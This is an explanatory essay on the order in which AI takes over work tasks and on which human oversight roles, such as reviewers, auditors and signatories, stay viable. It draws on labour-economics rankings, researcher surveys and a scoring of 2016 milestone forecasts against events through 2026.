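# The order in which AI takes over tasks and which human oversight roles still work

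## Doing work, checking work, and the roles people hold in oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor, check, correct or stop automated systems. The practice is older than AI; pilots have monitored autopilots for decades, and operators have monitored nuclear plants. But AI systems now write software, draft legal documents and read medical scans, which until recently only trained people did. Many of those people now spend part of their day checking what these systems produce, and laws and company policies often depend on them to catch mistakes.

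Whether people can check AI's work effectively depends partly on the order in which AI takes over tasks. If machines learn to produce a kind of work before they learn to judge it, people remain useful as checkers. But machines may also become better judges than people, produce more than anyone can read, or take over the work through which people learned to judge. People may then keep the role of checker but catch very few errors. Economists and computer scientists have long predicted the order of automation, but their predictions are hard to follow without a few distinctions.

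### Tasks, jobs and actual use

A job is a bundle of tasks, and AI takes over tasks. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote in a March 2026 study of the labor market that AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. A teacher does both, so AI's skill at grading does not mean the teacher's job will disappear, though the mix of tasks in the teacher's week may change a good deal.

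Capability, meaning what AI can do when tested, also differs from deployment, meaning what people use it for in real work. The same study reported that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while recorded use of Claude covered 33%. Some of the gap has nothing to do with ability. For instance, a language model could help authorise drug refills, but the researchers had not observed Claude doing it. They listed legal constraints, software requirements and human verification steps among the things that slow adoption.

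Both figures are rough. The 94% is out of date because it rests on ratings of what language models could do in early 2023. The 33% covers use of one company's product and gives only half weight to uses in which the AI assists a person. In a later survey by Anthropic (2026), respondents thought AI could do more of their work than the usage data for their occupation implied.

A more basic objection to measuring deployment from chat records is that the software sorting the chats usually does not know the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, instead surveyed workers across the US. They showed each respondent the ten most important tasks of that person's occupation and asked which ones the person did regularly and which ones AI helped with. AI use reached many occupations and tasks, but within most of them fewer than half of the workers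 used it. Scores of theoretical exposure (how far a technology could do or speed up a task) accounted for between 7% and 44% of the variation in use across tasks, depending on the score. So a good test result is weak evidence about how AI is used in a given office.

### Four kinds of task

The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) introduced the most influential way of sorting tasks in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They asked whether a task is mainly mental or mainly physical, and whether a machine could do it by following explicit, programmed rules. If a machine could, they called the task routine. Together, the two questions give four kinds of task.

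| | Cognitive | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Adding up a column of figures | Sorting parts into bins |
| Non-routine | Diagnosing a patient | Cleaning an office |

A task is "routine" in this sense if someone can write down how to do it, whether or not it is easy, dull or frequent. Autor and colleagues classed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as non-routine. Most adults do these things without much thought, but nobody at the time could write down how. Autor and colleagues quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this point, "We can know more than we can tell". A long calculation is routine because it is trivial to program, even though it is tiring for a person.

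The definition assumes that a programmer supplies the machine's rules, but a system that learns from examples does not need anyone to supply them. Such software existed in 2003, and Autor and colleagues noted in a footnote that it had played little part in the computer revolution up to then. At that time, the non-routine tasks were nearly the same as the tasks computers could not do. That is no longer true, and a second way of dividing work has become more useful for thinking about oversight.

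### Who writes, who judges, who answers

Execution is producing a first version of a piece of work. Evaluation is judging whether that work is correct and fit for use. A single software change illustrates both, as well as a third thing that people often confuse with evaluation.

Thousands of developers maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, in public. When a developer notices a fault and writes a correction, called a patch, that work is execution. Evaluation is when another developer reads the patch, raises any problems with its author and, if satisfied with the answers, offers a "Reviewed-by" line with their name. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* describes this line as an expert's opinion. It means that the reviewer has examined the patch technically, thinks it worthwhile, and knows of no issue that should keep it out, but does not guarantee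 that it works.

A patch also carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the author certifies that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to pass it on under an open-source licence. People who forward the patch towards the official version add their own sign-offs, so the list of names shows the route it took. Anonymous sign-offs are not allowed. The sign-offs show who is responsible for the contribution, but a patch can have all of them in order and still contain a bug.

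The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* sets the rules for patches written by AI. It shipped with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. An AI agent may not add a sign-off. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, ensure that it meets the licensing requirements, sign it, and take full responsibility for it. Patches should also carry a tag disclosing which AI tool helped. The tag is more open to dispute, since a proposal on the kernel mailing list in July 2026 would have deleted it but kept the submitter's duties unchanged.

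So AI may do all of the execution, but a person must still evaluate the result and answer for it. The rule doesn't ensure that this person can find the bugs. It also doesn't limit how many patches they can sign, and signing ten takes hardly longer than signing one, while reading ten takes about ten times as long.

Evaluation is distinct from non-routine work, though the two are easy to confuse. The economist Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives surgery as an example of non-routine execution and checking a document against a fixed standard as an example of routine evaluation. Proofreaders and sports officials mostly evaluate, using fairly settled rules, while floral designers mostly execute, without a rulebook to follow.

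Execution and evaluation are sometimes hard to tell apart. Four people who rated the same 200 task descriptions for Gan differed from one another by about 24 points out of 100 on average. Gan counts diagnosis, for example, as evaluation, because a doctor who diagnoses is judging something. For oversight, it is more useful to ask which piece of work somebody has to check. If an AI system produces a diagnosis, the diagnosis is the first version, and the doctor who decides whether to believe it is the evaluator.

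### Seven oversight roles

A person overseeing an AI system must be able to act on a fault as well as spot it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, and they measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. People in quite different roles can do this.

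- The *reviewer of every item* checks each output before anyone relies on it, like a radiologist who reads and corrects every AI-drafted report.
- The *sampling auditor* checks a random share of the output, usually afterwards, and infers the error rate of the rest.
- The *live supervisor* watches a system as it runs and can halt or override it, for instance with the stop button on a factory robot.
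- The *fallback operator* takes over the task when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- The *specifier* states the task, and what would count as success, before the work begins.
- The *rater* scores or compares a model's outputs, and developers use those judgments to train the model.
- The *signatory* is legally answerable for the result, whoever or whatever produced it.

One person may hold several of these roles. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides one of its wrong outputs and reports the pattern to the people who maintain the tool. In the same hospital, a senior radiologist may audit past decisions, and a safety officer may look for slow changes in the tool's accuracy.

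*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) gives a different list: operators, maintainers, reviewers, coordinators and auditors, sorted by their authority and by how they interact with the system. That list works for describing the people around a running system, but it has no separate place for the specifier and the rater, who contribute before the system runs, or for the signatory, who answers for it.

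Some of the roles differ more in timing than in skill. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), university tutors periodically read records of students' conversations with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers. They could help improve the system, but the student had already seen each answer by the time a tutor read it. A live supervisor could in principle have stopped an answer before the student saw it. This difference matters a great deal when a single error does lasting damage, but it may hardly matter when errors are frequent and do little harm.

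The specifier's skill is also separate from the reviewer's. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) distinguishes knowing what to want and what counts as success from being able to verify output. A restaurant owner may know exactly what a new kitchen has to do but be unable to inspect its wiring. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect firms to reorganise as a sandwich, with human intent at the top, machine execution in the middle, and human verification and "underwriting" at the bottom. Underwriting means taking responsibility for the result and bearing the loss if it is bad. In the terms above, the specifier works at the top, and the reviewer and signatory work at the bottom.

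Raters may make their own role unnecessary. In what Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse", experts turn their know-how into training data, which is then used to train their replacements. This is a mechanism in an economic model, and they did not measure how often it happens, but it suggests that a rater's usefulness this year is poor evidence of how useful they will be next year. A fallback operator has to be able to do the work at short notice, and skill at judging someone else's work may not be enough.

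### When a role is viable

An oversight role is viable if the person in it can tell good work from bad, can do so in the time available, adds something that a machine check does not, and will be succeeded by someone equally able when they retire. A role that fails any of these conditions may still formally exist for years.

A reviewer must be able to approve good work as well as reject bad work, because one who rejects everything catches every fault but is of no use. The reviewer's judgement does not have to be perfect. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to recognise the relevant risk and an action that would reduce it.

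People who know enough to check an AI's work may still not have enough time to do it. In small design workshops, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They thought it was better to focus on borderline cases or on the AI's known weak points. The workshops recorded how participants felt about the work, and did not establish how many errors each approach would catch.

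Gan has a compact way of writing the arithmetic down. Let *m* be the share of checking that a machine can do mechanically, *V* the human checking capacity, *G* the number of items, and *κ* the human effort that each item takes. When people cannot keep up, the share of work that receives a check is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*).

Suppose machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have capacity for half of the remainder. The checked share is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If output doubles and staffing stays the same, the checked share falls to 40%, even though the reviewers are as good as before. If machines can do all the checking, the share stays at 100% however much output grows.

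The third condition applies to that last possibility. When a program verifies each step of a formal proof, a person who rereads the steps adds little, though somebody may still need to check that the proof is of the right statement. A human checker who catches fewer faults than the machine still improves the result if some of them are faults the machine misses. Catalini and colleagues give a reason to expect such cases, since an AI that checks another AI may share its blind spots and produce false confidence. Human checkers can also make the result worse. People sometimes override correct outputs, and Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias.

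The condition about successors is the easiest to overlook, because today's experts can satisfy the other three even if nobody is learning to replace them. In Gan's model, people learn to evaluate by doing execution work when they are junior. If machines take over that work, the number of senior evaluators starts to fall only when the smaller group of juniors reaches seniority. Gan says this prediction is untested and cannot be tested on employment data ending in 2025.

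Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: the causal power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to keep paying attention), and fitting intentions. These conditions describe one person overseeing one system, whereas viability depends on the role, including how many items arrive, whether a program could do the checking, and who will hold the post in twenty years. A person could therefore meet all four conditions in a role that isn't viable. Viability is necessary for useful oversight but not sufficient. For example, an auditor with ample skill and time whose reports nobody has to act on lacks causal power and prevents nothing.

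The conditions also affect some roles more than others. A live supervisor may have only seconds to check an output, while a sampling auditor can choose a sample small enough to read properly. Volume is much less of a problem for a specifier, because one good description can govern thousands of outputs. Most of this does not apply to the signatory, who can be legally answerable for work without being able to judge any of it. The signature still gives an injured party someone to pursue, and gives the signatory a reason to find people who can check the work. But signing does not detect errors, so a signatory who cannot judge the work depends on someone else who can.

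## How the order of automation was predicted

A hospital or audit firm that trains people to check AI's work is betting on what machines will be able to do over the next few decades. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have published rankings of tasks or jobs by how soon or how easily a machine could do them. The rankings differ considerably, most sharply on mathematicians, truck drivers and salespeople. Much of the disagreement arises because the ranking methods use different inputs.

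### Rules first, expert judgement last

Autor and colleagues classified tasks by whether they could be written down as explicit rules, which also implies an order of automation. They expected computers to take over routine mental and manual tasks, such as record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service by bank tellers, sorting, and repetitive assembly. They expected little effect on truck driving or janitorial work. In diagnosis, legal writing, selling, and managing people, they predicted that computers would make workers more valuable.

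This last prediction matters most for oversight, and it comes from a small model of production. People supply *R* units of routine work and *N* units of non-routine work. Computers supply *C* further units of routine work, at a price *ρ* that keeps falling. Output is

*Q* = (*R* + *C*)¹⁻ᵝ × *N*ᵝ, with *β* between 0 and 1.

In the model, computers are perfect substitutes for people in routine work, so *R* and *C* add together. Employers will then pay for routine labour only what the equivalent computing costs, so the routine wage falls in step with *ρ*. Cheaper computing also increases the total amount of routine work, which makes each hour of non-routine work more productive. For example, a lawyer who can search past cases more thoroughly does better research. In the model, a 1% fall in *ρ* raises the non-routine wage relative to the routine wage by 1/*β* percent, or 2% if *β* is one half.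 Some workers who can do both kinds of work then switch to non-routine work.

Autor and colleagues tested the idea on American jobs. Government examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales, and Autor's team chose five of these to represent different kinds of task. They followed employment from 1960 to 1998, scoring each job on a 100-point scale based on the jobs of 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine mental work fell by 8.7 points, while the average for directing and planning rose by 11.5. Industries with more routine work in 1960 later adopted computers faster, though the amount of routine work explained only about a tenth of the variation in adoption between industries.

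Their scale for routine mental work recorded how far a job involves working to set limits, tolerances or standards. Much checking fits that description. An inspector who compares a machine part with its permitted dimensions is doing routine work by this measure, so the theory implied that computers would replace the inspector early. It also implied that a doctor who weighs up a doubtful diagnosis would benefit from computers. Under the theory, then, expert judgement was relatively safe from automation, but checking in general was not.

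### A risk score for 702 occupations

In 2004 Levy and Murnane, two of the three economists behind the rules test, returned to the example of driving. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had made several Toyota Priuses fully autonomous. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, concluded that the old boundary no longer held. With enough data for a machine to learn patterns from, they argued, engineers could already automate almost any task that did not run into one of three bottlenecks:

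- *Perception and manipulation*: for example, finding and handling irregular objects in a cluttered home.
- *Creative intelligence*: coming up with ideas or objects that are both new and valuable.
- *Social intelligence*: negotiating, persuading and caring for people.

They thought the main obstacle to automating creativity was stating what makes a new thing good, clearly enough to put it in a program. They believed programs could produce novelty without much difficulty, and pointed to software that already drew pictures and composed music. Because values also differ between cultures and change over time, they expected people to keep disagreeing about whether the machine had succeeded.

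To turn the bottlenecks into a ranking, Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each by hand, with a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

They then took nine O\*NET ratings for every occupation. Three concerned perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concerned creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts), and four concerned social skill (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others). They trained a statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier on the 70 labelled occupations to predict the labels from the ratings. The model can capture nonlinear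 relationships, so a rating may matter only once another is high enough. They then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated.

Frey and Osborne checked the program by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, which shows that the labels follow a pattern in the nine ratings. The test compared the researchers' opinions only with one another, so it is not evidence that the labels were right about the future.

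Frey and Osborne's famous result is that 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7. They thought these jobs could be automated within "perhaps a decade or two", but said they were not estimating how many actually would be. They left out wages, regulation and public resistance. The figure also depends on scoring each occupation as a whole. According to a review of prediction methods by the research group Epoch AI, later studies that scored the tasks within each job typically found far fewer jobs at high risk. One of them, by Arntz and colleagues in 2016, put the share at 9% across the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

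Telemarketers had the highest estimated risk of automation, at 0.99, and recreational therapists the lowest, at 0.0028. A first wave would automate transport, office work and factory production, and then automation would slow while engineers worked on machines' dexterity. Management, science, teaching and medicine would take the longest to automate.

Accountants and auditors scored 0.94, ranking 589th of 702 occupations from safest to most at risk. The job was one of the 70 that the researchers labelled by hand, and they gave it a 1, for automatable, so this score largely reflects their own opinion. The program's scores sometimes differed from the labels. Waiters and waitresses also scored 0.94, although the researchers had labelled that job as not automatable.

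Other jobs that are mostly checking or supervising are scattered across the list. Inspectors and testers scored 0.98, as did umpires and referees, and proofreaders scored 0.84. But judges scored 0.40, financial examiners 0.17 and compliance officers 0.08. Nuclear reactor operators and air traffic controllers both watch over a system and step in when something goes wrong, yet the operators scored 0.95 and the controllers 0.11.

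None of the nine ratings measures how hard it is to tell good work from bad, which is one reason to distrust these differences. A job can require careful judgement and still score as high risk if it involves little dexterity, originality or social skill. The score for auditors is therefore weak evidence about whether a machine could audit.

### Moravec on perception and movement

Finger dexterity has opposite meanings in these two rankings. Autor and colleagues used it to measure routine manual work, which they expected machines to take over. Frey and Osborne used it as a sign that a job would be hard to automate. An older argument about robots supports Frey and Osborne's view of dexterity as an obstacle, and goes further than they did.

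In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already match adults at some intelligence tests and at draughts, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Moravec attributed this to how human abilities evolved. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended not to survive, so natural selection has built a great deal of specialised machinery for these skills into the brain. People use it without effort or awareness, which is why picking up a cup feels easy. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so evolution has had little time to make people good at it, and they find it hard.

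If that is right, how much effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. An engineer building a robot has to recreate abilities that evolved over a very long time, while a program that plays draughts only has to match a recent and rather clumsy human skill. The argument also helps explain Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell, since people have the least conscious access to their oldest skills.

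Moravec did not score occupations, but his argument clearly implies that machines would master reasoning first and perception and movement last. By his reasoning, machines should take over document review before boiler repair. Later critics have disputed his evolutionary explanation. Frey and Osborne predicted a different order. In their results, jobs at high risk of automation required more manual dexterity on average than jobs at low risk (36 against 22 on O\*NET's scale) and much less originality (32 against 51). They expected robots to gradually overcome the problems of dexterity, and originality and social skill to protect jobs for longer.

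### Asking the researchers

Neither Moravec's argument nor Frey and Osborne's scores include firm dates. To get dates, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) answered. Respondents were similar to non-respondents in seniority and country of origin, but were cited somewhat less.

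The survey asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and when machines could fully take over certain occupations. Each milestone went to a random subset of 24 to 52 respondents. Half of the questions gave a probability and asked for a year, such as when the chance would reach 50%. The others gave a number of years and asked for the probability. Each person supplied three pairs of year and probability per question, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through them. They then averaged everyone's curves and reported the date at which the average reached 50%.

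| Milestone | Years from 2016 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 8 | 2024 |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | 2028 |
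| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 33 | 2049 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2050 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 43.4 | 2059 |

For occupations, the forecasts were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons.

This order is nearly the reverse of Moravec's. The respondents expected robots to fold laundry and outrun athletes decades before AI could compete with good mathematics students, a forecast that proved badly wrong. Their order is much closer to Frey and Osborne's, with original thought near the end, but the two are not independent, since machine-learning researchers had also helped choose Frey and Osborne's labels.

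The dates are fragile because they depend on how the question was framed. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. A separate group, asked a nearly equivalent question about every *occupation*, gave 122 years. Respondents also gave later forecasts when they estimated the probability for a fixed year than when they estimated the year for a fixed probability. Those with first degrees from Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. The order of the milestones is probably a little more trustworthy than the dates, at least among milestones that respondents were asked about in the same way.

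A larger survey followed in October 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six venues. They asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks and collected roughly 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year if it chose to.

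Between similar surveys in 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Respondents in 2023 also expected faster general progress than those in 2016, but they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that the researchers compared. They also gave later dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

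*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the results, lists the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. The only physical one was installing the electrical wiring in a new house (17 years). The others were working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12), replicating a good machine-learning paper (12), researching and writing one (19), proving publishable theorems (22), and solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27). The forecast for publishable theorems had moved from about 2059 to about 2045, but it was still among the latest.

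The 2023 survey also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs, followed by science. These are the respondents' own fields, so they may have given these answers partly because people see the difficulties of their own work most clearly.

The surveys have a larger gap on oversight, since none of the 32 milestones in 2016 was for a machine to judge someone else's work as well as an expert can. The closest was for a game-playing machine to explain its own moves to a layperson, which respondents expected in about ten years. The researchers were forecasting when machines could do tasks, so their dates show little about when they thought human reviewers would fall behind.

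### Scores for exposure to AI

The third group of economists to rank whole economies mostly stopped trying to predict dates or full automation and measured exposure instead. Two of their methods are especially useful to compare because they start from very different evidence.

The economist Michael Webb used patents, on the theory that inventors patent what they expect a technology to do. According to Epoch AI, Webb extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "sort" and "products", from the text of AI patents, then looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's descriptions of what workers do. A task scores higher the more its description overlaps with the patents, and an occupation's score combines the scores of its tasks. Applying the same procedure to patents for older software and for industrial robots gives a separate ranking for each.

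Jobs with high scores included clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists and power plant operators, while those with low scores included food preparation workers, postal carriers and college instructors. This contradicts the 2003 ranking most directly on office work, which Webb's method scores as less exposed than average. Epoch AI found that Webb's scores were middling for most broad groups of occupations, including managers and professionals, and above average for farming and mining, so the method does not clearly rank well-paid work first. The patents also predate generative AI, and many concerned jobs such as sorting farm produce.

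In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues reversed the older order more completely. They asked whether ChatGPT or a similar system could at least halve the time each O\*NET task takes. People experienced in using such models rated the tasks, as did GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released that year, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely. The most exposed occupations included mathematicians, blockchain engineers, journalists, and accountants and auditors. Ten years earlier, Frey and Osborne had given mathematicians a 0.047 probability of automation, the same as floral designers.

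Part of this reversal follows from how Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure. They measured exposure to language models and counted physical skills as unexposed from the start, so the low scores of athletes and farm machinery operators are not evidence about what robots can do. Exposure also does not mean replacement. Mathematicians count as exposed if a model halves the time their tasks take, even if they still have to supply every important idea. Occupations that rely heavily on scientific and critical-thinking skills tended to have lower exposure, so the most intellectually demanding jobs do not always come first.

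Other exposure measures give different answers. Epoch AI compared several that researchers had built specifically for AI, including Webb's but not Eloundou's, whose data were not public. The two that agreed best were based on AI benchmark results and on a 23-item checklist of whether a task suits machine learning, but one explained only 8% of the variation in the other. Other pairs showed no correlation. However, the AI measures all rated managers and professionals as more exposed than older measures of automation had. That general shift is better supported than the ranking of any single occupation.

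Some evidence links the scores to actual hiring. Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2020 that companies more exposed to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer of the jobs that the scores marked as exposed. The result held for Webb's scores and two others, though less firmly for the checklist. It concerns hiring by particular firms, and it doesn't show whether AI replaces an auditor or lets three auditors do the work of four.

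### Five jobs compared

Moravec did not rank occupations, so the Moravec entries below are inferred from his general argument. The entries for the rules test are likewise inferred from the test for jobs that Autor and colleagues did not classify.

| Job | Moravec (1988) | Rules test (2003) | Risk score (2013) | Survey (2016) | Exposure scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant or auditor | Early | Calculation early, judgement late | 0.94 | Not asked | High (task ratings) |
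| Truck driver | Late | Little effect | 0.79 | 2027 | Low (task ratings) |
| Retail salesperson | Unclear | Gains from computers | 0.92 | 2031 | Below average (patents, for sales jobs as a group) |
| Surgeon | Late | Late | 0.004 | 2053 | Low for operating (task ratings) |
| Mathematician | Early | Gains from computers | 0.047 | 2059, for publishable theorems | High (task ratings) |

The predicted order of automation for truck drivers and mathematicians depends on the method. Frey and Osborne and the 2016 respondents predicted that truck drivers would be automated well before mathematicians, while Moravec's argument and the 2023 task ratings imply that mathematicians would come first. Under the rules test, neither would be replaced, because in 2003 nobody knew how to write down the rules for either job.

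The predictions come closest to agreeing about surgeons, though for different reasons. Moravec's argument implies that a surgeon's manual work is hard to automate. Frey and Osborne give physicians and surgeons a single low score, based on originality and care for patients as well as dexterity. If robots became dexterous while AI remained poor at dealing with people, Moravec's reason would no longer hold, but part of Frey and Osborne's would. If AI could diagnose but not operate, Moravec's reason would still hold and Frey and Osborne's would weaken. Surgeons would still perform operations but might no longer decide whether to operate.

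The 2013 score and the 2023 ratings both place accountants and auditors near the front of the order of automation. Frey and Osborne's 2013 score meant that computers could eventually do every task in the job, whereas Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings meant that a language model could speed up much of it. Accountants prepare accounts and auditors check them, but both rankings give the two professions a single score, so a high score doesn't show whether demand for auditors will rise or fall. If AI mainly speeds up preparation, auditors will have more accounts to check and may be in greater demand. If it mainly speeds up checking, a company may need fewer of them.

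## The order in which tasks were taken over

The 2016 survey of AI researchers is the easiest of the older rankings to score, because the respondents put dates on 32 narrowly described tasks. They expected robots to fold clothes by about 2022 and AI to do research mathematics by nearly 2060. By December 2026, AI systems were proving research theorems, while a robot that folds towels in a French laundry still worked more slowly than a person. Most of the other forecasts were closer, and the overall verdict depends heavily on which tasks are compared.

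### Two scorings from 2023

Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts about six and a half years after the survey, against what AI developers had publicly shown by February 2023. The survey allowed a leading lab a year to build each system, so Levermore used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. Those forecasts implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would be met, and ten were.

Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The respondents scored 0.21, while a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the respondents' order contained some information. Making every forecast 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner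 also worsened the score. By the time of this analysis, AI had advanced faster than the respondents expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

These scores are based on little data. Only eight of the 32 forecasts gave a milestone at least an even chance of arriving by then, and Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once. The method also rounded probabilities down, which made the respondents look a little worse than they were.

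In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander listed almost the same achieved milestones as Levermore, but also counted the high-school history essay. Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts until comparing them with a repeat of the survey from summer 2022. In the repeat, the order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. The median respondent expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the repeat survey closed, and Alexander's judges thought it met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

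Alexander suggests that respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard task, regardless of when they were asked. Forecasters who do this look accurate whenever progress roughly matches the pace they assume. The good score of early 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, and the harder milestones, which nobody could score then, are a better test.

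### Eleven milestones in December 2026

The 2016 forecasts exist in two versions. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the raw medians from respondents who named the year when a milestone would have an even chance of being reached. The fitted medians from Grace and colleagues also use answers from respondents who estimated probabilities for fixed years. The raw medians bunch at round numbers, particularly ten years, so the ranks below use the fitted ones. Milestones that arrived in the same year share the average of their ranks.

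| Milestone | Raw median (years) | Fitted median (years) | Reached | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 | 3.6 | 2019 | 1 | 1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 5.5 | 5.6 | Not yet | 2 | 11 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 5 | 7.2 | 2022 | 3 | 5 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 10 | 7.8 | 2022 | 4 | 5 |
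| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 8.2 | 2021 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Write a history essay that gets high marks at school | 7 | 9.6 | 2023 | 6 | 7 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game to a layperson | 10 | 10.2 | 2022 | 7 | 5 |
| Turn a short video into one from a new angle | 10 | 11.6 | 2021 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 10 | 11.8 | April 2026 | 9 | 9 |
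| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 35 | 33.8 | December 2025 | 10 | 8 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 43.4 | Mid-2026 | 11 | 10 |

The dates up to 2023 are Alexander's judgements. Each later date marks an event that differs slightly from the milestone's wording.

The Putnam date is based on the contest of 6 December 2025. An official proctor gave the problems to the start-up Axiom as each part of the exam began. Its system, AxiomProver, solved all twelve and wrote the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), it finished eight of the solutions within exam time. The best of 4,335 students scored 110 points out of 120 and the median student scored 2, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical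 Competition* (2026). Eight problems are worth 80 points, so AxiomProver beat the best students only if the solutions it finished later also count, and the milestone's wording sets no time limit.

*LEAP* (2026) lists three other systems that solved all twelve problems of that exam, each by building up a proof over many rounds. But the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none when it had to write whole formal proofs directly, even with 128 attempts per problem. In November 2025, shortly before the contest, the model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) scored 118 on the previous year's exam, on which the best student had scored 90. Using that earlier date would not change the Putnam's rank.

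The date for running is an inference from a longer race. On 19 April 2026, the humanoid robot Flash finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, navigating by itself. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Flash's average pace was just under 12 minutes for 5 km, which is faster than any person has run that distance. Only six teams finished the previous year's race, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Their robots all took more than two and a half hours, and operators guided them the whole way.

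The theorems milestone is the hardest to put a date on because it requires AI to come up with publishable theorems as well as prove them routinely and autonomously. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the "unit distance" conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. By August, AI systems were settling open questions in batches, which is a fair reading of "routinely". People had still posed the questions, so a strict reader might not count the milestone as met, although by then there was no longer any doubt that AI could do the proving.

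### How well the predicted order held up

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If *d* is the gap between a milestone's predicted and actual rank, and *n* is the number of milestones, then

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

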